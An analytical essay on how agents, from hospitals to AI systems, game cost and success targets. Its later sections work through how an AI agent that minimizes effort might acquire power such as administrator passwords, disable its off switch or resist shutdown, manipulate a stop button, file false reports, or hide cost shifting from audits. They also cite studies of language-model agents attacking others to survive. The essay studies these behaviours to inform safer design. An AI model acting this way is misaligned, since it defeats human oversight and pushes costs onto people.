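The strongest evidence that targets can work also comes from a waiting list. By March 2003, almost nobody on England's list had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. All four countries had public health systems, but only England published ratings of its hospitals and threatened their managers' jobs. Misreporting is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Auditors who spot-checked 41 English trusts found errors in 19 but evidence of deliberate misreporting in only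 three.

The Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want* reports that, among 161 English trusts, those with shorter average waits had higher readmission rates. One possible reason is that full hospitals can only keep waits short by sending some patients home too early, but a correlation can't establish this.

### An easier target and a one-month bonus

A&E waits later grew again. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), hospitals last met the 95% target in 2013–14, and in 2025–26 only 74.9% of visits ended within four hours. From 2023, NHS England, which runs the health service, set easier interim targets of 76% and then 78%, mostly for March alone.

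An easier target lets hospitals miss the four-hour limit for more of the hard cases. In 2025–26, English A&E departments received 28 million visits, and about 4.8 million of them, or 17%, led to a hospital admission. These patients usually take the longest. Under a 78% target, all of them could wait more than four hours, as long as about 94% of the other patients left in time. Under a 95% target, hospitals would have to find beds within four hours for at least 71% of admitted patients. The lower target therefore lets hospitals drop the slowest cases, as an agent that minimizes average time would.

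NHS England has encouraged hospitals to start with easier cases. Patient Safety Learning quotes a board paper that proposed reaching 78% by focusing on patients who don't need a bed, children, and "near miss" cases just over the limit. Meanwhile, waits of 12 hours or more have risen from about 3% of patients before the pandemic to about 10%. The Nuffield Trust's *Over 2 in 5 of most elderly patients wait over 12 hours* (2026) found that 43% of patients over 80 who were admitted in 2025 had waited more than 12 hours, compared with 19% of those aged 21 to 30.

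The easier targets probably didn't cause most of these long waits, because hospitals have also run short of beds. The National Audit Office reports that beds were 92% full on average in 2025–26. In April 2026, patients who were well enough to leave took up 14.7% of bed days. NHS England collects the reasons for delays in leaving only for patients who have been in hospital at least a week, so it has much less information about what happens on wards than in waiting rooms.

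In March 2025, NHS England also offered hospitals bonuses from a £150 million fund, partly for good or improved results in that month alone. Boothman, Pinedo and Boyle (2025), in *Capital Incentive Schemes*, describe a trust that raised its four-hour performance from 67.1% in February to 88.4% in March. It then had the steepest decline of the trusts that had surged into the top ten. Some trusts could count visits to minor-injury units toward their results, which improved their figures without changing their main A&E departments.

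Nationally, the bonus had little visible effect. Performance rose by 1.6 percentage points between February and March 2025, compared with 1.9 points between December and January, when no bonus was at stake. Boothman and colleagues therefore consider the national improvement within normal variation, though they suspect gaming by individual trusts.

The 2026 scheme made it harder for hospitals to earn money by neglecting the patients with the longest waits. A hospital could earn a share of £80 million if its main A&E department got 90% of patients out within four hours and had fewer than 5% wait 12 hours or more, according to the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance ‘no cause for celebration’* (2026). Overall performance reached 77.1% that March, but more than 135,000 people still waited 12 hours or longer.

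### A fixed price for each hospital stay

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, used to reimburse hospitals for the costs of treating each patient. In 1983 it began paying a fixed amount per case, based on the diagnosis. Hospitals could keep whatever they didn't spend, so they had a reason to minimize their own cost per case. If each day in a bed costs a hospital $400, discharging a patient three days early saves it $1,200, even if a nursing home or a daughter who takes time off work then has to provide the care.

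*Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System* (Kahn, Keeler and colleagues, 1990) covers 14,012 patients who had one of five diseases. Between 1981–82 and 1985–86, the average hospital stay fell by 24%, and the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%.

That fall in deaths is partly because the count stopped at discharge, and patients who leave sooner have less time to die in hospital. Mortality within 30 days of admission, which includes deaths at home and in nursing homes, fell by only 1.1 percentage points after adjusting for how sick patients were. Mortality within 180 days hardly changed. There is still no sign in the broader count that faster discharge increased deaths overall, and Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment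 System*, conclude that the payment change had no effect on mortality after hospitalization.

But hospitals did pass some of the work on to others. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) found that hospitals discharged more patients in unstable condition. Prolonged nursing home stays became slightly more common. *Characterizing pre-discharge interventions to reduce length of stay for older adults*, a review of later research, reports that referrals to nursing homes and other follow-up care rose from 38% to 60%, although these figures probably describe one group of patients and not the whole country. When relatives took over the care, neither the hospital's accounts nor Medicare's included their time.

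National averages can also hide harm at the hospitals that lost the most money. *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments* compares hospitals by how the new system changed their average payment. At hospitals where payments fell, a larger share of deaths occurred in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference in mortality disappeared within one or two years. Some patients apparently died months earlier than they otherwise would have, which a one-year mortality rate can miss. Readmissions also rose, and hospitals had little financial reason to prevent them because each one usually brought a second payment.

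Before-and-after comparisons can give a payment system too much credit or blame, because medicine keeps changing for other reasons. Germany introduced a similar system in the 2000s, and the average stay fell from 7.8 days in 2004 to 6.8 in 2010. But *Does the implementation of a new payment system for hospital services induce changes in the quality of health care?* shows that stays had been getting shorter at about the same rate since 1995. Mortality after discharge also fell, and neither change was clearly due to the new payments.

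From 2016, Medicare counted more of the cost of a joint replacement by holding hospitals in selected areas responsible for spending up to 90 days after discharge, including any nursing home stay. *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model in California* found that hospital stays became 4% shorter for the Medicare patients the program covered, relative to areas outside it, and that more patients went straight home. Hospitals could no longer save money by sending patients to a nursing home, but even a 90-day measure can favor cost shifting, because they could still save by relying on relatives, whose time cost the hospitals nothing.

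### Promises of fast delivery

Delivery companies can cut delivery times by putting their drivers and other people on the road at risk. For years, Domino's Pizza offered American customers a free or discounted pizza if their order took more than 30 minutes. In December 1993, a jury in St. Louis awarded more than $78 million to a woman who had been injured when a Domino's driver ran a red light, and the company ended the guarantee within days. Domino's maintained that the guarantee was safe. One verdict can't settle whether it was, since even careful drivers have accidents. Settling that would require comparing accidents per mile with and without the guarantee.

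A similar dispute arose in India over companies that promised groceries in ten minutes. Delivery workers went on strike in December 2025, and the next month the labor minister, Mansukh Mandaviya, pressed the companies to stop advertising fixed delivery times. Blinkit, one of the largest, dropped its ten-minute slogan. Deepinder Goyal, who then ran its parent company, had argued that deliveries were fast because stores were close to customers. He said riders averaged about two kilometers in eight minutes, or 15 kilometers per hour.

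If that is right, the company itself mostly paid for the speed, by opening more stores. But an average can include riders who rush to make up for delays at the store or in traffic. Removing a slogan also doesn't change a rider's incentives if pay still depends on the number of deliveries.

### Emissions that cross a border

A country that counts only the emissions within its borders can lower its total by closing a steelworks and importing the steel. Economists call the resulting rise in emissions abroad carbon leakage and express it as a share of the reduction at home. If a country cuts 100 tons and emissions elsewhere rise by 14, the leakage rate is 14% and global emissions still fall by 86 tons. If the rate were above 100%, the policy would increase global emissions.

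That 14% is the average estimate from 25 economic studies that Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion reviewed in 2014. Most of the estimates lay between 5% and 25%. They are model predictions of what firms would do, and evidence from actual trade is mixed. In 2015, Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, imported about 8% more carbon in goods from countries without them. But in 2022, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence that multinational companies had moved emissions out of Europe in response to its carbon market between 2007 and 2014.

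Those companies had little reason to move, because carbon prices were low for much of that time and the European Union gave many exposed industries free permits. Leakage could be higher if carbon were expensive and companies got no free permits. The EU is phasing out free permits for several industries, and since January 2026 it has made importers liable for the emissions from producing goods such as steel, cement and aluminum. In Branger and Quirion's review, charges of this kind reduced average leakage from 14% to 6%. The EU's charge began with mostly basic materials, so manufacturers could still import finished products made from foreign steel without paying it.

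### What separated the better targets from the worse ones

| Target | Next stage on the meter? | Could hard cases be refused or delayed? | Independent evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A&E within four hours, at 95% or more | No | Rarely, once inside | Death records |
| New eye appointments | No | Yes, by cancelling follow-ups | Incident reports, after the harm |
| Medicare's fixed payment | No | Yes, by discharging early | Death records and patient studies |
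| Joint replacement, including 90 days of follow-up | Yes, except relatives' time | Partly | Medicare's payment records |
| Domestic emissions | No, until importers had to pay | Yes, by importing | Trade and company data |

Measuring the next stage as well helps, but it can't be the whole explanation. The four-hour target covered only the time before patients reached the ward, yet it still seems to have saved lives, because faster treatment helped patients as well as the score. At the eye clinic, however, measured and unmeasured work competed for the same appointments. A designer should therefore first ask whether the easiest way to improve the score also improves what the score doesn't measure.

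Refusing cases matters most when a few cases account for much of the cost. Typically, only three or four patients in an A&E department were nearing the four-hour limit at a time, and about as many doctors were on duty, so staff had little opportunity to choose among them. Surgeons have more choice, and Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates made some of them reluctant to take high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a 2% death rate expects two deaths, and one more raises the rate to 3%. Turning down one dangerous case can therefore protect the surgeon's record more easily than improving their surgery can.

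Independent records helped show whether these targets worked. Hospitals recorded their own waiting times, but another agency recorded deaths, which are also much harder to disguise by relabeling. Bevan and Hood suspect that the government avoided looking for gaming because it also benefited from good results. A company that advertises how cheaply its AI agents finish tasks would have a similar reason to avoid looking for gaming.

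### Why an AI agent may behave differently

Hospitals probably shift fewer costs than a pure cost minimizer would. Doctors care whether patients live, and Gruber and colleagues expect them to treat a stab wound immediately whatever the target. Bevan and Hood also describe organizations that reported their own failures, including a hospital that suspended its transplant program after poor results. An agent trained only to reach a success floor at the least measured cost has no comparable reason to avoid shifting costs. It may also try thousands of ways to lower its measured cost during training, while a hospital manager might try a few in a year. Developers can then copy whatever the agent learns to every machine that runs it.

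Some methods of gaming, however, depend on people. A hospital's staff entered the times that determined its fines, but a designer can prevent an agent from altering its meter. The hospital bonuses encouraged a burst of effort in March because managers knew which month counted. An agent can't time its effort this way if it can't tell which tasks will count toward its score.

Developers can also retrain an agent with a wider measurement boundary and see whether it leaves less work for other people. The NHS could not run a comparable experiment, because that would have meant repeating 2004 without the four-hour target.

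## Does minimizing effort make an agent less dangerous?

Unlike hospital staff, a cost minimizer isn't restrained by concern for patients. Some researchers have hoped that minimizing cost would restrain it instead, because the most dangerous plans usually take a lot of effort. "Effort" here can mean any of the costs discussed so far.

### Why a low-effort agent might stop early

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) uses a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Suppose the broom runs a program that maximizes the probability that the cauldron is full. Even with this modest-sounding goal, if the probability is already 99.9% and the broom has resources to spare, it will use them to raise the probability slightly, perhaps by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks. In *Mild optimization*,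 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the extreme case, in which an agent uses up all the energy in the universe because one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule) can always slightly improve the expected outcome.

Minimizing effort subject to a success floor removes this incentive. Suppose the broom starts with a 10% doubt that the cauldron is full, and each check takes one unit of effort and halves the remaining doubt. A broom that only maximizes its certainty never stops checking. One that minimizes effort checks once if the floor is 0.95, 7 times if it is 0.999, and 17 times if it is 0.999999.

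The comment on *Defining a limited satisficer* that proposed minimizing effort and harm together also suggests that the agent go through possible solutions in rough order, starting with the least effort and harm, and take the first one that is good enough. The order is only rough because sorting every option exactly would take too much computation. In the commenter's lighting example, the curtains come early, the satellite that blocks the sun comes much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the agent would almost certainly never reach it.

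In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, Eric Drexler argues that stronger optimization can make a system safer if its task is limited in space, time and scope. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because the designers removed everything that didn't help it go fast. In the same way, developers who penalize an AI system for using memory and computation will tend to end up with one that can't do much besides its task. Drexler adds that planning a perverse scheme also takes resources, so such a system would have no spare time for it.

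Drexler's argument is partly about what a system retains from training, so it applies best to narrow systems such as translation programs. It is weaker for a general-purpose agent that needs to know about locks, budgets and people to do its ordinary work. Drexler also wants the system penalized for both its resource use and its unintended effects on people.

### When harm is easy

A second commenter on Armstrong's post objected to the "tacit assumption here that messing with the outside world involves effort". If making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes about as much work as making only the ten paperclips, an agent that accepts any good enough plan may choose either one.

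Suppose an agent has to make a room dark at night. Turning off the room's six lamps one by one takes 6 units of effort, but turning off the nearby main switch for the whole building takes 1. An agent that minimizes only effort cuts the power to the building. If the harm to everyone else is equivalent to 500 units, an agent that minimizes the sum of effort and harm compares 501 with 6 and turns off the lamps. The first commenter's ordering therefore works because it includes harm, which designers find hard to measure.

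Armstrong agreed with the objection and said it was why he wanted to penalize such outcomes directly. His own proposed criteria barely mention effort. One is that agents with other goals should fare about the same whether or not the limited agent exists. He also suggests a test in which designers give the agent imaginary destructive powers that take no effort to use and see whether it would use them. An agent restrained only by effort would fail this test whenever destruction saved it effort.

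Minimizing effort can select a harmful plan even though effort and harm may well be positively correlated across all the plans an agent could adopt. Suppose 1,000 plans reach the success target, and each has an independent 1% chance of being a harmful shortcut that takes less effort than any honest plan. A plan picked at random is harmful 1% of the time, but the plan with the least effort is harmful more than 99.99% of the time, because it is harmful if even one of the 1,000 plans is a shortcut.

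Yudkowsky makes a similar point about agents that minimize their impact on the world. Such an agent may try as hard as it can to reduce its impact to zero, down to the twentieth decimal place, and that effort is likely to expose any flaw in how the designer measured impact. He wants an agent that gets its impact fairly low and then stops. A penalty on thinking might produce one, at least until the agent found a way around it.

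Moral philosophers have found the same problem in theories of how people should act. Joe Slater, in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023), criticizes the view that people are morally required to do only as much good as they could with a reasonable amount of effort. He adapts a case by Tim Mulgan in which a trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man named Bob so that his body falls there.

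In some versions of the case, helping is so dangerous that the bystander is permitted to do nothing. If shooting Bob is slightly easier than pushing the sandbag in such a version, the effort-based view permits the murder. An agent that had to save the ten people with the least effort would do worse, because it would be required to shoot him.

Slater considers requiring people to do the most good they can at roughly the same level of effort. A designer could let an agent use up to 10% more effort than the minimum to avoid harm. If the easiest plan takes 10 units, the agent may choose a harmless plan that takes 11, but not one that takes 11.1. If the allowance applied again at 11 and at each new level, the agent might never stop adding effort. Slater finds both the single and the repeated allowance unsatisfactory as moral theories. A designer can still use the single allowance in engineering,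 but has to measure harm to apply it.

### Becoming a maximizer to save effort

Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that an agent with a modest target may turn itself into a maximizer, an agent that pursues the same goal without limit. A maximizer is at least as good at achieving the goal, so becoming one is a way to meet the target. If the agent can easily rewrite itself, and working out a suitable plan is hard, rewriting itself is "the easier way to go".

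A success target alone allows an agent to rewrite itself into a maximizer, but minimizing effort can make that its best choice. Suppose the task takes 10 units of effort and rewriting itself takes 2. If the maximizer's later work doesn't count, the agent saves 8 units by rewriting itself. If all that work counts, becoming a maximizer is probably the plan that takes the most effort. Yudkowsky compares the first case to a very intelligent person who gets lazy and builds an AI to do the work. He wants the new AI's efforts to count against its builder, which raises the problem of defining subagents.

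A commenter on the 2011 post gives an example of an agent that rewrites itself in order to meet its target. A contestant on a game show wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can refuse to get 10. She will accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected prize before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she turns herself into a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the 9 and get 10, so her expected prize is (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

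The problem arises because she reapplies the target at each decision. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that chooses its whole strategy at the start can plan to refuse the 9. An agent that solves the constrained problem chooses its strategy this way, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself for this reason, although it might still do so to save effort.

### Power as an investment

The case for low-effort agents also depends on how much work they have to do. Suppose each task takes 10 units of effort, and a tool that costs 50 units reduces this to 1. The tool could be a faster computer or control of the building's lifts. For n tasks, the total effort is

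> without the tool: 10n
>
> with the tool: 50 + n

| Number of tasks | Effort without the tool | Effort with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 51 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 |
| 6 | 60 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,050 |

Acquiring the tool reduces total effort if the agent has at least six tasks. An agent with one short task has no reason to acquire it, but an agent that minimizes its total effort over 1,000 tasks will acquire it before starting. One very large task creates the same incentive as many small ones.

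*On Regularised Utility Functions* (2019), a blog post, applies this reasoning to ways an agent might get around the cost. A very capable agent penalized for using energy might invent a computer that uses almost none. Inventing it would take a great deal of energy and thought, which wouldn't be worthwhile for an agent that only had to make a million paperclips but might be for one that could make a billion trillion. The post therefore recommends small goals and heavy discounting of the future.

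Discounting weakens the incentive. If each task counts for a fraction g of the one before, the tool saves at most 9/(1 − g) units, which exceeds 50 only if g is above 0.82. But discounting also gives later damage less weight. With g at 0.8, 100 units of damage ten tasks from now count as only about 11.

Even one short task can justify acquiring power if doing so takes little effort. If a tool takes 5 units of effort to acquire instead of 50, using it reduces the total effort for a single task from 10 to 6. An agent might need only one request to obtain an administrator's password that opens every door in the hospital. Giving the password back would take further effort, so an agent that minimizes only effort would keep it.

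Gaining power takes more effort when other people resist. A commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post suggested that an agent with a modest target might make modest requests, because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition and could end in defeat. In the example, if opposition raised the effort needed to get the tool from 50 to 500, the tool would save effort overall only from the 56th task. Good security could therefore deter an effort-minimizing agent that has a limited amount of work, but it would be less of a deterrent if the agent became more capable and could get past it with less effort.

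Drexler expects competition to encourage this kind of economy, since systems have to deliver results within limited time and resources. *On Regularised Utility Functions* predicts instead that developers in a race would leave such penalties out because they make agents less effective. Both could be right about different costs. A company has a commercial reason to reduce the computation it pays for, but not to penalize its agent for acquiring passwords.

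### No limit on the price of success

Minimizing effort restrains an agent only when the agent has an easier way to reach the success target. Suppose the best ordinary plan takes 10 units of effort and succeeds 94% of the time, and the only other plan takes a million units and succeeds 96% of the time. If the target is 95%, the agent has to use the second plan on half its attempts. This raises its average effort from 10 to about 500,000 units for one extra percentage point of success.

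If the agent faced a penalty for failure instead of a floor, it would choose the high-cost plan only when the penalty was about 50 million units or more per failure. A designer who sets a floor of 0.95 has therefore, in effect, imposed that penalty, probably without knowing it. Likewise, if only a harmful plan reaches the floor, even an agent penalized for harm has to use that plan on some attempts, unless the designer allows it to give up.

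By contrast, Armstrong's limited agent would fail rather than disrupt the world. A commenter on his 2015 post noted that an agent with a fixed target does little once it has met the target, but "would use everything it has" against an opponent who made the target hard to reach. For example, if staff lock a corridor to keep the hospital robot out, the robot has a reason to get the door open because it must still reach its success target.

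Armstrong replied that this is the behavior he wants to avoid. People usually consider how hard a problem is before deciding how good a result to ask for. He wants to automate that step too, so that the target depends on the circumstances. The locked corridor would then lower the target instead of increasing the effort.

The restraint disappears when no plan can reach the floor. Under Pan and colleagues' rule, the agent then ignores cost and maximizes its chance of success, just as Soares's broom does. A fault that lowers the best possible success rate from 0.951 to 0.949 could therefore turn an agent that keeps cost low into one that accepts any cost. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* suggests restricting the computer that the AI runs on instead of building a superintelligent system and then restraining it. This physical limit would hold even when no plan can reach the floor, as long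 as the agent can't get access to other computers.

The designer also has to specify whose estimate of success counts. In the discussion of his 2011 post, Armstrong considers an agent that must never let its own estimate fall below a threshold. Once the estimate is high enough, the agent would blind itself or switch itself off so that no new evidence could lower the estimate. For an agent that minimizes effort, avoiding new evidence is also the easiest option. Someone other than the agent should therefore check whether it has succeeded.

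### Shutdown before and after success

Once the hospital robot has delivered its sample, shutting it down doesn't lower its score, and it saves energy if idle time counts. This is an advantage over Soares's broom, but only if the task is over. If the robot is scored on a series of deliveries, shutting it down partway through prevents the remaining ones.

A shutdown before the robot succeeds counts against its success target. Suppose the robot has a careful plan that takes 10 units of effort and succeeds 99% of the time, and a careless plan that takes 6 units and succeeds 95% of the time. People shut it down during 4% of attempts, and each shutdown counts as a failure that took the plan's full effort.

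With the careful plan, the robot succeeds 0.96 × 0.99 = 95.04% of the time, so it can meet a floor of 0.95 without disabling the off switch. If it does disable the switch, the careless plan meets the floor too, and the robot saves effort overall if disabling the switch takes less than 4 units. A robot that maximized its success would disable the switch however much effort that took. Minimizing effort therefore reduces the incentive to disable the switch, and making the switch harder to disable reduces it further.

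If people shut the robot down during 10% of attempts, this protection fails. The careful plan then succeeds only 89.1% of the time, so the robot has to prevent shutdown on some attempts, however much effort that takes. If preventing shutdown takes a lot of effort, the robot uses the careful plan and prevents shutdown on about 60% of attempts, just enough to reach the required success rate.

Counting shutdown as success creates a different problem. Soares considers a program whose goal is to fill the cauldron until someone presses a button, and to be suspended after that. If being suspended is easier than filling the cauldron, the broom has an incentive to get the button pressed. Being suspended would usually be easier for a low-effort agent. For example, if filling the cauldron takes 10 units of effort and annoying Mickey into pressing the button takes 1, a broom that minimizes effort will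 annoy Mickey instead of filling the cauldron.

The designer can instead adjust the score so that the broom expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares explains that this is equivalent to making the broom assume nobody will ever press it. The broom won't tamper with the button, but it will approve an update that deletes the button's code as useless. Penalizing effort makes this worse, because keeping the button working takes computation or maintenance and doesn't benefit the broom. Soares wanted an agent that protects people's ability to use the button but doesn't try to control it. In 2017 he knew of no method that achieved both while also letting people switch the agent's goal.

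### Comparing the five costs

The table compares how each cost affects these incentives. Every entry about power and shutdown rests on argument alone. The middle column has limited support from an experiment in which Pan and colleagues' hopping robot incurred steep costs under high floors. That experiment involved no drastic or harmful plans, so the parts of the column about such plans also rest on argument.

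| Cost | Incentive to acquire power | If only a drastic plan reaches the floor | Incentive to resist shutdown before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weak for slow projects, strong for anything that quickly provides more helpers | Takes it, however long it lasts | Strong if resisting takes seconds |
| Computation | Strong if other machines' work isn't counted | Takes it, however much thinking it needs | Strong if one command is enough |
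| Energy | Weak for large construction, strong for control of other people's equipment | Takes it, however much energy it uses | Strong, since blocking a signal takes little energy |
| Resources in general | Weak if holdings and access rights count | Takes it at any price | Weak only if people's loss of control also counts |
| Departure from a default | Weak if the default rarely acquires power | Makes the default's rare successes common, including harmful ones | Weak if the default almost always accepts shutdown |

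The first three costs deter large projects better than they deter small acts with large consequences. Disabling an off switch may take a second, a few dozen tokens and less than a joule. Minimizing time also leaves people less time to notice a problem. *On Regularised Utility Functions* suggests instead sharply penalizing the agent for finishing sooner than expected, so that people could keep up with what it was doing.

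Penalizing resources in general could directly discourage an agent from acquiring power if the penalty covers what the agent holds. In the tool example, a penalty of 10 units per task for holding the tool would outweigh the 9 units it saves, so the agent would never acquire it. But the designer would have to notice each kind of power and set a penalty for it separately.

Of the five costs, only departure from a default can be high for a small act just because the act is unusual. If the default ignores a stop command once in 1,000 attempts, an agent that always ignores it departs from the default by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even if ignoring it takes no effort. The success target can still require such a departure, as it did with the fire door, if the default ignored the command in most of its few successful attempts.

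## Can a cost be designed so that shifting it does not pay?

An agent shifts costs because doing so improves its score, so a designer can try to remove that gain. The most direct way is to count work done by people and other programs as part of the agent's cost.

### Counting helpers' work

Suppose the designer adds x kilojoules to the hospital robot's energy total for each minute of staff time it uses. The total is then 2 + 8x kilojoules for the porter plan and 15 for the back route, so the robot switches to the back route once x exceeds about 1.6. With staff at $20 an hour and electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a minute of staff time is worth 8,000 kilojoules, so the designer's estimate of x could be thousands of times too low and still lead to the right choice.

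Helpers without a meter are harder to deal with. One option is a default charge that counts any work passed to them as slightly more than the same work done by the agent. In the two-source model, the agent then does all 10 units itself. This avoids a loss of 20 when each unit costs other people 3, but gives up a gain of 5 when each unit costs them 0.5. The charge covers only requests that the designer's software can detect, so it would miss dirt pushed into a corridor or a helper that the agent builds and then leaves to act alone.

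### Charges and audits

To catch shifting that the meter misses, the designer can audit some attempts and charge the agent for what the audits find. If shifting saves s, an audit finds it with probability q, and the charge is F, then shifting doesn't pay as long as

> q × F ≥ s, which means F ≥ s/q

If an agent saves 8 by shifting a cost and audits catch one such shift in ten, the charge for a caught shift must be at least 80 to cancel the expected gain. Because this charge depends on the saving and the chance of detection, rather than equaling the harm as Pigou's does, it can also deter shifts that would have lowered the total cost.

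The charge must be higher if audits make mistakes or the agent can hide the shift. If audits also wrongly flag 1% of honest attempts, shifting raises the agent's chance of being charged by only 9 percentage points, from 1% to 10%, so the charge has to be about 89. If instead the agent can spend 1 unit to halve the chance of detection, a charge of 80 is too low, because hiding the shift costs the agent 1 + 0.05 × 80 = 5 on average and saves it 8. The charge would have to be 140 to cancel that gain.

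For an agent that learns by trial and error, a charge that is rarely applied may not prevent cost shifting, however large it is. Suppose training compares eight attempts at a time, four of which shift costs. Audits miss all four in 66% of such groups, and training then reinforces shifting. If the training method also divides scores by their standard deviation, it largely cancels the effect of a larger charge, as it did with length penalties. The push against shifting when audits catch one of the four is then less than 40% as strong as the push toward it when they catch none, whatever the charge, so on average the agent would learn to shift costs. Auditing every training attempt solves this, and the charge then needs to be only 8. However, the agent may behave differently later if it can tell when audits are rare.

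The designer can also count an attempt as a failure if an audit finds that the robot shifted costs. A robot that otherwise succeeds 98% of the time could then shift costs on at most 31% of its attempts and still meet a success floor of 95%. If its success rate were closer to the floor, it could shift costs less often.

### Several caps at once

The designer can cap each cost instead of converting them all into one unit. Suppose the hospital allows at most 12 minutes, 20 kilojoules, 5 compute units and 2 minutes of staff time per delivery. The dash and the stored script exceed the caps on energy and staff time, and the porter plan exceeds the cap on staff time. Only the back route and the usual route remain. Whichever cost the robot then minimizes, it takes at most 2 minutes of staff time, compared with up to 8 before.

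The caps have to apply to each delivery, not to the average. If they applied to averages, a robot minimizing energy could use the porter on a quarter of deliveries and the back route on the rest. Every fourth delivery would then take 8 staff minutes, even though the average would be exactly 2. Caps also protect only what someone has listed. If the back route runs past sleeping patients, these four caps don't protect them.

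### Behavior near a limit

A cap on a resource can also change how an agent behaves as the resource runs out. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose gains and losses change its budget and which must stop when the budget reaches zero. With a large budget, the agent takes the action with the best average result. With a small budget and many rounds to go, it becomes cautious, because running out would make it miss all the later rounds. With a small budget and few rounds to go, it takes risks, because it has few later rounds to miss and never bears a loss larger than its remaining budget.

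One of their examples is an assistant that must keep a user's satisfaction above zero. It has 10 points left and one answer to give. A moderate answer gains 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise. An extreme answer gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is better for the user, with an average of 7 points against 4.5. But the assistant can lose only 10 points, so its own averages are 8 and 9, and it gives the extreme answer.

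Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would change nothing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the designer has to reward a safe alternative instead, which works only if some available action can't lead to the bad outcome. The same limit weakens audits. If an agent has only 50 left to lose and a 0.1 chance of being charged, a shift that saves 8 brings an average charge of 0.1 × 50 = 5, however high the official charge is.

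Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a game that starts with a budget of $1. In each round, a silver coin pays $1, and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Over three rounds, starting with gold yields $6.88 on average and starting with silver yields $6.50. Over ten rounds, silver is better, at $11 against $10. Three reasoning models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold for the short game and silver for the long one. When told to answer quickly, all three chose silver in the short game too. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical test. The prompt asked for the highest expected return, so the models that gambled were also following instructions.

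Other experiments threatened language models more directly, but calculation alone doesn't explain their results. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a financial agent that did its work properly under normal conditions but took risky actions when further company losses would lead to its dismissal. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents in a simulated world needed energy to stay alive. GPT-4o attacked others in 83% of trials, but in only 17% when the researchers described the same situation as a game. An agent that only calculated its remaining energy would have behaved the same way in both cases.

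Budgets can also make agents stop too soon. In *R³-Bench*, models with a tight budget shared across problems mostly failed a problem because they had used the budget on others. With a looser budget, the most common failure for four of the models was to stop after partial progress, even though the budget was large enough for the problem. Staying under a cap therefore doesn't show that an agent is economizing sensibly.

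### Stopping and reporting

Tight caps may leave no plan at all. If the hospital lowers its limits to 10 minutes and 1 staff minute, the back route is too slow and the usual route takes too much staff time. An agent that must still reach its success floor has to break a cap. The designer can avoid this by ranking the requirements:

1. The agent discards every plan that breaks a cap.
2. If the remaining plans can reach the floor, it minimizes cost among them.
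3. Otherwise it stops and reports that it found no acceptable plan.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses a similar order, in which the agent first rules out actions that would harm the people it serves and then pursues its own objective. The paper contrasts this with earlier work by Saisubramanian and colleagues, in which the agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can within a permitted loss of performance. That agent will cause harm if it can't do the task otherwise.

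A report that the job is impossible can't count as a failure, or the success target would push the agent back toward forbidden plans. But if the report counts as neither success nor failure and takes 1 unit of effort when the job takes 10, the agent saves 9 units by making a false report. If audits catch one false report in ten, the penalty would have to be 90 units to deter them. Alternatively, a separate planner could check each report. The agent's measured effort should also include the time people spend reading its reports and finishing its jobs. And the agent needs a safe way to stop, since a robot that halts in a doorway with a blood sample blocks the door and delays the sample.

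Permission to stop may not be enough for agents based on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested trained agents on tasks that didn't make clear which contact the user meant, and none of the agents learned to ask. It cites earlier work suggesting that models learn to ask only from examples of asking. Developers can also block some actions from outside the model, as the POLAR system does with requests whose effects are hard to reverse. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software tools, lets providers label a tool as destructive, but the label is only advisory.

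### Charging for harm that nobody listed

Charges and caps both need a list of harms. Researchers have tried to avoid needing this list by penalizing an agent for actions that reduce what it can do afterward. For example, breaking a vase rules out every future in which that vase is intact.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how quickly the agent could reach each possible state of its environment. If reaching state s takes N steps, its reachability R(s) is γᴺ, where γ is slightly below 1, and it is zero if the agent can never get there. The penalty compares the current state with a baseline:

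> penalty = average over all states s of max(R(s) from the baseline − R(s) from the current state, 0)

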